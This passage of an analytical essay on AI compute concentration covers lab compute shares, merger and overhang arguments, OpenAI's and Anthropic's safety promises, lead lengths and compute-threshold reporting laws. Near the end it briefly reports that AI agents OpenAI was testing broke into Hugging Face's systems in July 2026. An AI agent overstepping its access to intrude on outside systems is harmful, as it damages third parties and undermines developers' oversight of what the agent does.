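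At these rates, a ranking from December 2025 goes out of date quickly. By the middle of 2026, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available, nearly double its earlier figure, even after renting some to Anthropic. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google, more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months before.

### A forecast for 2028

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel expects the two labs' share to grow much faster than in Epoch's illustration. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and data centres. He knows the contracts and supply chains better than most outsiders, but his firm does better when investors believe the boom will continue.

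According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic each began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5, taking about 30% of the compute added worldwide. Signed contracts would give them 40% to 50% of what is added in 2027. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, which brings the total to roughly 200. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever buys them ends up with a larger share of computing power than of electricity.

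On these numbers, the two labs would hold "most of the world's compute" by the end of 2028 only if they took about three quarters of that year's new capacity. This assumes that they take 45% of new capacity in 2027 and that each watt installed from 2026 onwards counts as three older ones. If they took half of the new capacity in 2028, they would finish the year with about 41% of the world's compute. Patel mentions shares of 70% to 80% for 2028, but he is much less sure of them than of the figures for 2027.

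Patel thinks this is possible because the two labs can outbid everyone else. Compute typically costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. He thinks taking 70% of the market would raise the price to between $25 million and $50 million, which the labs could pay only if their models stayed well ahead of everybody else's. Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell so much. Patel adds that the labs had been holding back their best models for safety reasons, which lets competitors catch up and lowers what a leading lab earns per megawatt. Several American states were also restricting data centres.

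The *Compute Forecast* published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, was more cautious. It projected that the world's compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027, and that the largest two or three developers would have a 15–20% share. Compute has grown slightly faster than that so far.

Even if Patel is right about compute, the two labs might not dominate in capability as much as they do in compute. He estimates that most leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts each, a small fraction of Anthropic's capacity, but considers their models not very far behind. A large share of compute lets a lab make more attempts to improve its models, but competitors can copy much of what works.

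### If the boom ends

All of this assumes that investors keep paying. By late November 2026 they had become nervous. Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026), an issue of an investment newsletter, put chip stocks about 40% below their June peak and the newly listed Anthropic below its IPO price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that shares in the cloud firms CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30% in October alone. Falling share prices don't amount to a bust, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times that of a year earlier.

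Chips would become cheap in an AI bust, but Tom Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that compute could still become more concentrated. He compares AI with the railways and thinks a similar collapse could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway companies borrowed heavily to lay track long before there was enough traffic to pay for it, and many failed in the panic of 1873. In a comparable AI bust, the likely buyers would be companies with large profits from something else, such as advertising or online shopping.

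Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* doubts that a generative AI bust would leave newcomers something useful, as past busts did, because the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing. It says open-weight models might be an exception, since anyone could keep using them after their developers failed.

The leading labs might not survive a bust. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. If a lab in that position defaulted, control of the chips would pass to its suppliers and lenders. A bust could therefore leave fewer labs, give the hyperscalers control of more compute, and slow the overall build-up. Critics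 usually expect concentration to bring advanced AI sooner, but in this case it would probably arrive later even though compute had become more concentrated.

### What pooling would gain

Critics who expect concentration to speed things up usually have pooling in mind. Suppose the five labs had merged at the end of 2025. The merged project would have had 6.1 million H100e, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI, the largest of them, or 3.5 times as much. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. The time it would have needed to reach the same amount on its own is the t that solves

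4^t = 3.5, so t = ln 3.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. Moving OpenAI's figure to either end of its interval changes the answer to nine and a half or thirteen months. A merger of just OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained four and a half.

Merging gives a one-off gain, because the merged project starts about eleven months ahead but its compute then grows no faster than before. The gain is worth more time when growth is slower. If compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, having 3.5 times as much would be worth sixteen months.

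However, a large part of the 6.1 million serves users and isn't available for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic leaned more towards research that year, spending $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and about $2.7 billion on inference. Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

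Subtracting the compute that serves users doesn't change the gain if all five labs use the same share of their compute for research. If that share were half and the merged project kept serving everyone's users, it would have 3.1 million H100e for research, compared with OpenAI's 0.87 million. The ratio would still be 3.5 and the gain would still be eleven months. The gain shrinks only if the other labs use a smaller share for research than OpenAI does. If each of them used a third while OpenAI used half, the merged project would have 2.7 times OpenAI's research compute, and the gain would be about eight and a half months.

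The gain would be larger if the project stopped serving the public and used every chip for research. It would then have seven times OpenAI's research compute, a gain of about seventeen months. Forethought's worry that a sole project would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems therefore matters for timing as well as for power. But a project that sold nothing would lose the revenue that pays for next year's chips, so it would need funding from a government or very patient investors.

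I think even eleven months overestimates how much sooner a merger would bring advanced AI. In eleven months, a lab normally gets more chips and also finds better ways to use them, whereas a merger supplies only the chips. These would be spread across many sites and include several incompatible types. Patel says Anthropic trained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when it had far more, partly because distant clusters are hard to coordinate. Most of the pooled compute would therefore go into extra experiments. Many of these have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and bureaucracy might also slow a merged project. On the other hand, the labs would no longer repeat each other's work in secret, though nobody outside them knows how much of their research is duplicated. A gain of several months seems more likely to me than a full year.

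### Starting early to avoid a jump

Some people at the labs have argued that reaching AGI sooner could be safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive early and for progress to be slow afterwards. Part of his reason was compute overhang, meaning existing compute that nobody yet uses for frontier AI.

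The argument is that an early start would avoid a sudden jump in capability by using up compute as it becomes available. If the first AGI arrives when there are few AI chips, its developer can improve it only as fast as factories produce more, which leaves people time to find problems and adapt. If the same AGI arrived ten years later, there would be far more chips, and a developer could rent or buy a great many at once, so capability could jump in weeks.

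For this to work, the early start must not itself cause companies to build many more chips. OpenAI's early start did, because ChatGPT set off the investment boom. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and OpenAI has since worked hard to enlarge the supply. It has joined SoftBank, Oracle and MGX in Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan, and forecasts its capacity will pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports a plan for 30 gigawatts by 2030, about sixteen times what the company had at the end of 2025. AGI has not yet arrived, so whoever builds it will have much more hardware to run it on than they would have had in 2023.

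A defender of Altman's argument could reply, with some justification, that compute a lab already uses is not an overhang. At the end of 2025, a lab as large as OpenAI could in principle have grown ninefold by taking over every running AI chip in the world, while the five labs together could have grown only 2.6-fold. As the labs' share rises, less compute is left for a sudden expansion, so in this narrow respect concentration of use makes a jump less likely.

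But the definition leaves out the chips that labs use to serve customers, which they could quickly switch to research. Anthropic, for example, shares one pool of compute across all its workloads. A lab that split its chips evenly between customers and research could double its research compute within days by turning customers away, and Patel expects both leading labs to shift gradually toward research anyway. A lab with an AI that could do research could also use those chips to run more copies of it. One estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* is that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. If any of those copies could do a researcher's work, progress might jump even though no chips had been idle.

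The overhang argument was reasonable for a company that took the supply of chips as given, but it is a poor justification for multiplying that supply. It could still support spending on AI research that uses existing chips, or a limit on how many new chips the industry builds.

### Why the effect on timelines is limited

Dominant companies may also have less reason to innovate. Suppose a company earns 10 from its current model and could develop a better one that would earn 15. If it has no competitors, the new model would mostly replace its existing sales, so the company would gain only 5. A challenger with no existing sales would gain the full 15. If development costs 8, only the challenger would profit from building the new model. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out this argument in 1962. If it applied to a single merged lab, AGI would arrive later.

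This effect probably doesn't apply strongly at present. New models have been finding new customers much faster than they replace old sales, as Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in revenue shows. An American monopolist would also still have Chinese competitors. The historical evidence is mixed. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and it could afford such research partly because its parent company's profits were secure. The effect would be stronger in a slower market, where most AI customers already had a model they were content with.

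The supply of compute sets a firmer limit, because a lab can grow faster than the industry only while there is compute outside the leading labs for it to take. If the five labs had absorbed all the AI compute running at the end of 2025, they would have had 2.6 times as much. World capacity grew by about the same factor in the following year, so absorbing it all, with no new chips, would have advanced the five by roughly one year of the industry's growth. Putting all of it in a single lab of OpenAI's size would have advanced that lab by a little over two years of growth.

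After that, Epoch points out, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's output of chips. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading labs, judging by the deals Anthropic had signed. The hyperscalers that build most of the data centres are more constrained, since their investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

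Otherwise growth in the labs' compute will slow within a few years, but it won't stop, because chips will keep improving and even constant investment would add to the total for years. The larger danger for timelines is that a few successful labs persuade investors to fund far more chips than they otherwise would, as happened after ChatGPT. This effect has no fixed limit, and it depends more on how much money the labs make than on how many there are.

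## How long a lead lasts, and two lab promises that depend on it

Much of the case for concentrating compute assumes that a rich lab with a long lead would use part of it to be careful. Two leading labs have made promises along these lines. OpenAI said in 2018 that it would stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and in 2026 rewrote the promise so that a delay depends largely on Anthropic having a significant lead. Both promises require somebody to judge who is ahead and by how much, which is hard when leads last only weeks or months.

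### A counterweight to Google

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's origins comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the lab and gave it $38 million, sued it in 2024 for turning a charity into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The judge then dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was about the deadline, so it didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

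The case made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", run as some sort of nonprofit, and a month later he said a distributed future seemed safest. Musk remembers a similar purpose. He said in a podcast interview, described by Fortune (2023), that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit to balance Google's power in AI.

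The founders talked about safety too, but they feared Google's power most, and they acted on that fear. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Decoder quotes Nando de Freitas, who worked at DeepMind at the time, calling most of what the emails say about the lab "absolute rubbish" and describing its staff as simply scientists.

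OpenAI's founders were racing from the first day. Hours before the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He and co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook, but the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. Two months after the launch, Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months.

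By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more compute. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked to go from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He believed that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI later planned to spend five times that figure on compute in 2026.

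The need for money led to a dispute about control. Musk and the others agreed to set up a for-profit company, and Musk asked for a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They had raised the same objection against Google. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI), in 2023.

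### The promise to step aside

In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should not risk the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI's charter, published later that year, made this a commitment to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

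In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would be a promise of low enmity. The charter counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if another project reaches safe AGI with OpenAI's help, and a lab that believed this would have no reason to cut corners to beat such a project. But the promise covers only rivals whose values OpenAI approves of, and two years earlier its founders had seen their strongest rival as a potential tyrant. Nobody outside OpenAI has a say in whether a project qualifies or how close it is to AGI.

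OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause. In 2023, it still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves it out. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may well be what the company intends, but the charter was still on its website in June 2026, so OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the promise. In the new text, OpenAI does expect periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the old clause, because nobody has to stop competing, but it could apply even when no rival is ahead.

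A lab could, in good faith, never apply such a clause. Frontier labs tend to advance together, so evidence that a rival is two years from AGI usually suggests that OpenAI is about two years away too. If first place changes every few weeks, the lab in second can expect to be first again soon. Stafford and Trager's pact breaks down when the follower is this close, even though it gives the follower technology. Under OpenAI's clause, a close follower is supposed to stop and gets nothing in return.

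### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic, founded by seven former OpenAI leaders (Fortune, 2026), made a promise about its own models instead. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people create biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic thought these safeguards were necessary to keep risk acceptable. If its models improved faster than it could build the safeguards, it would have to stop for a while. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

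Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
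- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That situation is the most likely one, and in most of the models of racing it is also the most dangerous. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

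The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. The model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, which Anthropic currently interprets as fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant, so Anthropic has to decide, partly by guessing what competitors have built but not released. The appendix on competitors is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

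Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what the whole industry does. It argues that if one careful lab stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a press statement reported by Firstpost.

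In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act, especially when politicians were more interested in competitiveness. Some safeguards for more advanced models were also more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND had found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought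 this would defeat their purpose.

Critics considered this a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now think labs' safety commitments are worthless, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" In Anthropic's defence, it had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But some employees had described the policy to outsiders as binding, and people had judged the company partly on that basis.

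Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives the critics a stronger argument than broken faith. In the model, a convincing promise to move slowly slows competitors too. But a promise won't convince them if the firm is likely to drop it when competition gets tougher, which is when they would most need to believe it. Anthropic can reply that nobody else was slowing down in response to its pledge, and Gan's result about labs that slow down alone supports its position.

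The old policy did have some effect. Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content because its own rules required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic says it could afford these safeguards at a reasonable cost. Pausing could have cost the company its position at the frontier, and it gave up that commitment before ever having to keep it for long. Voluntary promises seem able to make labs buy extra protection, but there is much less evidence that they can make a lab give up its place in the race. (Labs did pause some work later in 2026, though after security incidents and not because they had time to spare.)

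### Whether a safer rival adds a racer

OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, former OpenAI leaders started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after leaving OpenAI. So three of the five labs with the most compute came from attempts to improve on an existing lab or to escape one. Most of the models described earlier predict that each new lab made the others more reckless.

A newcomer can still lower the overall risk if it is much safer and has a good chance of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing lab has a 20% risk of causing a disaster if it finishes first, and the newcomer would have a 5% risk. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning, its entry reduces the overall risk as long as competition raises the existing lab's risk by less than 7.5 percentage points. If its chance is one in ten, the limit is only about 1.7 points. Competition will probably raise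 the newcomer's risk too. If that risk rises to 10%, the limit at a one-in-three chance falls from 7.5 points to 5.

In February 2018, Musk wrote that even with Tesla's money, the probability of OpenAI being a counterweight to Google was "small", though not zero. If he was right, founding OpenAI could have reduced the risk of a disaster only if it barely sped Google up. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Tesla from OpenAI, warned him that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and use it at a larger scale.

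OpenAI became a far stronger competitor than either of them expected. This made it a real alternative to Google but also sped up the race, as the investment boom after ChatGPT shows. Altman's original defence was that somebody would build AI anyway. If another start-up would have set off the same boom a year or two later, OpenAI's founding added little pressure. That is possible, but it's hard to test, and any founder could make the same argument.

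In 2015, Google was close to being the rich, dominant lab with time to spare that the case for concentration relies on. Its lead was still visible in early 2018, when Karpathy counted 83 Google submissions to a leading conference, against 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. OpenAI's founders gave up whatever safety a long Google lead might have provided because they didn't trust Google with the result. Someone concerned mainly about accidents could reasonably call that a mistake, but a second strong lab also makes it harder for the first to control everything, so someone concerned mainly about power could defend the decision even if OpenAI had never won.

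Labs can also become less keen on new competitors once they are ahead. Willison (2026) reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, proposing to release an open model about as capable as GPT-3. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Having fewer new labs might reduce racing, but it would also protect OpenAI's position, and nothing in the email suggests that safety was the reason.

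### Leads of weeks and months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top place on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

This probably exaggerates how often one lab really overtook another. Labs release models at different times, so two equally good labs would keep swapping places, and a very small difference in score is enough for a swap. The index also leaves out unreleased models that labs use internally, so a lab that looks level with its rivals could be months ahead. Still, the record provides no evidence that any lab has had a year's lead that it could use to be more cautious.

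Seven weeks is also short compared with the review times in Anthropic's own policy. If Anthropic removes important parts of a report on a highly capable model before publishing it, outside experts must review the full version. Anthropic has to send it to them within a week of giving the report to its board, and asks for their comments within another 30 days. The review could therefore take 37 days, or three quarters of a typical stay at the top, not counting the time needed to fix any problems.

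The gap between the best closed models and the best that anyone can download is longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average score difference was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

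The gap between the top two labs limits how long the leader can pause without losing first place, while the gap between the leader and open-weight models limits how long everybody else has to prepare. If a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems, banks and hospitals may have only about four months to fix their software before anyone can download something similar, and no regulator can recall the weights after that. Merging the leading American labs would let the leader pause for longer, because its nearest competitor would then be months behind instead of weeks, but it would do much less to give everybody else more time to prepare.

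### How a capability reaches smaller spenders

A large budget doesn't keep a capability exclusive for long, because training a model to any fixed standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps. Money buys a certain number of computations, depending on the price of hardware, and an algorithm turns these computations into a model with a certain performance:

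performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the hardware's price performance (computations per dollar) and f_a is the algorithm's efficiency. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that the same performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders improve as well. By the time smaller developers reach the old frontier, the biggest spenders have moved beyond it.

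Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to meet a dangerous capability, and that everyone else will follow. How long this takes depends on the size of the budget gap and the speed of the efficiency gains. Suppose a leader trains a model with a new capability, and a second lab has a tenth of the leader's budget. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the second lab can afford an equally good model after t years, where

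g^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln g

The delay t is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year, and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold every year. The same formula gives the delay for other budgets.

| Follower's budget compared with the leader's | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

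Several of Pilz and colleagues' examples are close to the slower rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold improvement each year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold improvement each year.

By the same formula, each doubling of the ratio between the leader's budget and the follower's adds only 7.6 months to the lead at the slower rate, or 4.6 at the faster one. To stay four years ahead by spending alone, a lab would need around a hundred times its rival's budget.

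### Why followers are closer than their budgets suggest

The measured lags are much shorter than those in the table. If budgets alone explained the lag, a four-month lag would mean that the follower was spending between 55% and 69% as much as the leader. But by Patel's estimates, most leading Chinese labs have no more than a tenth of Anthropic's capacity.

This is partly because a lab's total compute is a poor guide to how much it takes to train one model. According to Patel, Anthropic needed only a small part of its compute to train Mythos, so a follower with far fewer chips might be able to manage a comparable training run. It would have far less compute left for experiments and customers, but it can skip many of the experiments if it already knows roughly what worked.

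Followers can catch up in several ways. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, details leak, and labs still publish some of their methods. A follower can also train on a leading model's answers, or start from weights that another company has released, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also warn that competitors or governments might steal a leading model's weights, in which case the follower needs hardly any training budget.

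The formula also assumes that the follower's budget stays fixed. If that budget doubles every year while efficiency triples, the follower's effective compute grows sixfold each year, and the delay for a lab that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget falls from 2.1 years to 1.3. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending brings almost no improvement and smaller developers can catch up completely.

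Other forces make leads longer. The biggest spenders have raised their budgets faster than anyone else, and some design their own chips. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that if AI becomes good enough to improve chips and algorithms, the labs with the most compute could run more automated researchers and move further ahead.

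Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once a model can greatly speed up research, and the seven-week leads of 2024 to 2026 might be a poor guide to that period. If automated research produces a long lead, Anthropic would have to keep that promise just when continuing would be most rewarding.

The power a company gains from a short lead in capability may outlast the lead. Customers who have built the company's model into their work may stay with it after a competitor has caught up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google adding its chatbot to its search engine and office software, which makes switching harder.

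### If almost anyone could build AGI

Most of the concern about racing involves a few well-funded labs. In a post for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal describes a situation she considers much more dangerous, in which a large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She extends a familiar pattern in which large organisations make most of the progress and smaller teams soon reproduce it with far fewer resources. The danger could spread very quickly if individuals gained access to much more compute, labs couldn't keep their software secret, and unsafe AGI were much easier to build than safe AGI.

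The number of developers matters because a single reckless one could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each developer able to build AGI had an independent 1% chance per year of causing one. The chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 3% with three developers and 95% with 300. Extra competitors make the race safer in Polborn's model, but the model assumes that every player fears the catastrophe and weighs it against winning. That assumption is reasonable for companies, but less so for a large population that includes people who don't believe in the danger or who want to cause a catastrophe.

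OpenAI's founders disagreed about this in its first months. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that if AI could improve very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. In March, Brockman was more optimistic, suggesting that many agents with similar capabilities could keep a bad one in check.

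Whether good AI systems can defend against harmful ones depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, the leading lab can use its model to find and fix weaknesses before less capable models can exploit them, so even a four-month lead could be valuable if the lab shares its findings quickly. In biology, the attacker may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that a better model may still not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, and that small developers could be the first to develop some dangerous biological capabilities. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did.

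Bergal's argument is a good reason to keep the number of people who can build AGI small, but only a limited reason to give a few labs enormous budgets, because a leader's spending doesn't stop costs from falling for everybody else. If the frontier labs publish their weights or fail to protect them, the capability will spread even sooner. Keeping it among a few labs would require better security, limits on the release of the most dangerous models, and perhaps controls on who can buy large numbers of chips.

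## What outsiders could see: reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

Keeping dangerous capabilities among a few labs does little for everyone else if nobody outside can tell what those labs are doing. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have tried to deal with this by requiring reports from the largest developers, which they identify by compute and revenue. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned who was responsible within eight days, but warning signs had been building up inside OpenAI for two months before the attack.

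### Why regulators count chips

Sastry, who worked at OpenAI at the time, and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Compute is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide, quantifiable because officials can count the chips, and excludable because a seller or cloud company can refuse a customer. Very few companies supply it. When the paper came out in 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

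Governments could use these properties to estimate each lab's capacity from public information, require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, keep an international register of chips, or check what kind of work a data centre is doing without reading the data. These measures depend more on the number of suppliers than on the number of labs.

Sastry and colleagues also give two reasons for governments to watch training as well as finished products. A trained model can run on so little compute that no regulator could find every copy, and a model could cause serious harm before anyone outside the lab has used it. They thought this second danger might be even greater inside a lab with poor security, where the model could more easily reach private code and data.

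### Laws with a compute threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, above which a law imposes duties on a developer. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one.

| Law | Threshold | Main reports | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
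| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Public safety framework and model reports; critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's, plus a statement of ownership; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), SB 315 defines a critical safety incident exactly as the California and New York laws do.

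A rough calculation shows whom these thresholds catch. Suppose an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the American threshold in 29 days, at a cost of about $170 million if the chips were rented at $2.50 per hour each. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough compute to do this in under two days, if it could have used all its chips at once. The American threshold therefore covers any lab that can spend a few hundred million dollars on a model, and the European one covers companies that can spend about $17 million.

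California uses revenue to narrow the group further. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish a basic report by the time it releases a new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that these model reports are public, whereas the EU requires similar disclosures directly to regulators.

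New York's legislators first defined covered developers by compute cost, but National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they agreed to switch to the same $500 million revenue test. The final act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, as IRMI explains. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, which could matter more than the original wording if the technology changes quickly.

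The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the state legislature. New York also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. OpenAI plans to spend an average of $1 million on compute every ten or eleven minutes in 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

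### What the thresholds miss

A fixed threshold gradually stops covering the capabilities that led lawmakers to choose it. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that first took 10²⁷ operations will take less than 10²⁶ after about two years, and developers will be able to reproduce it without reporting anything. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must choose between raising the threshold, which keeps the law focused on the few labs at the frontier, and lowering it to keep covering a dangerous capability as it spreads, which means watching more and more companies.

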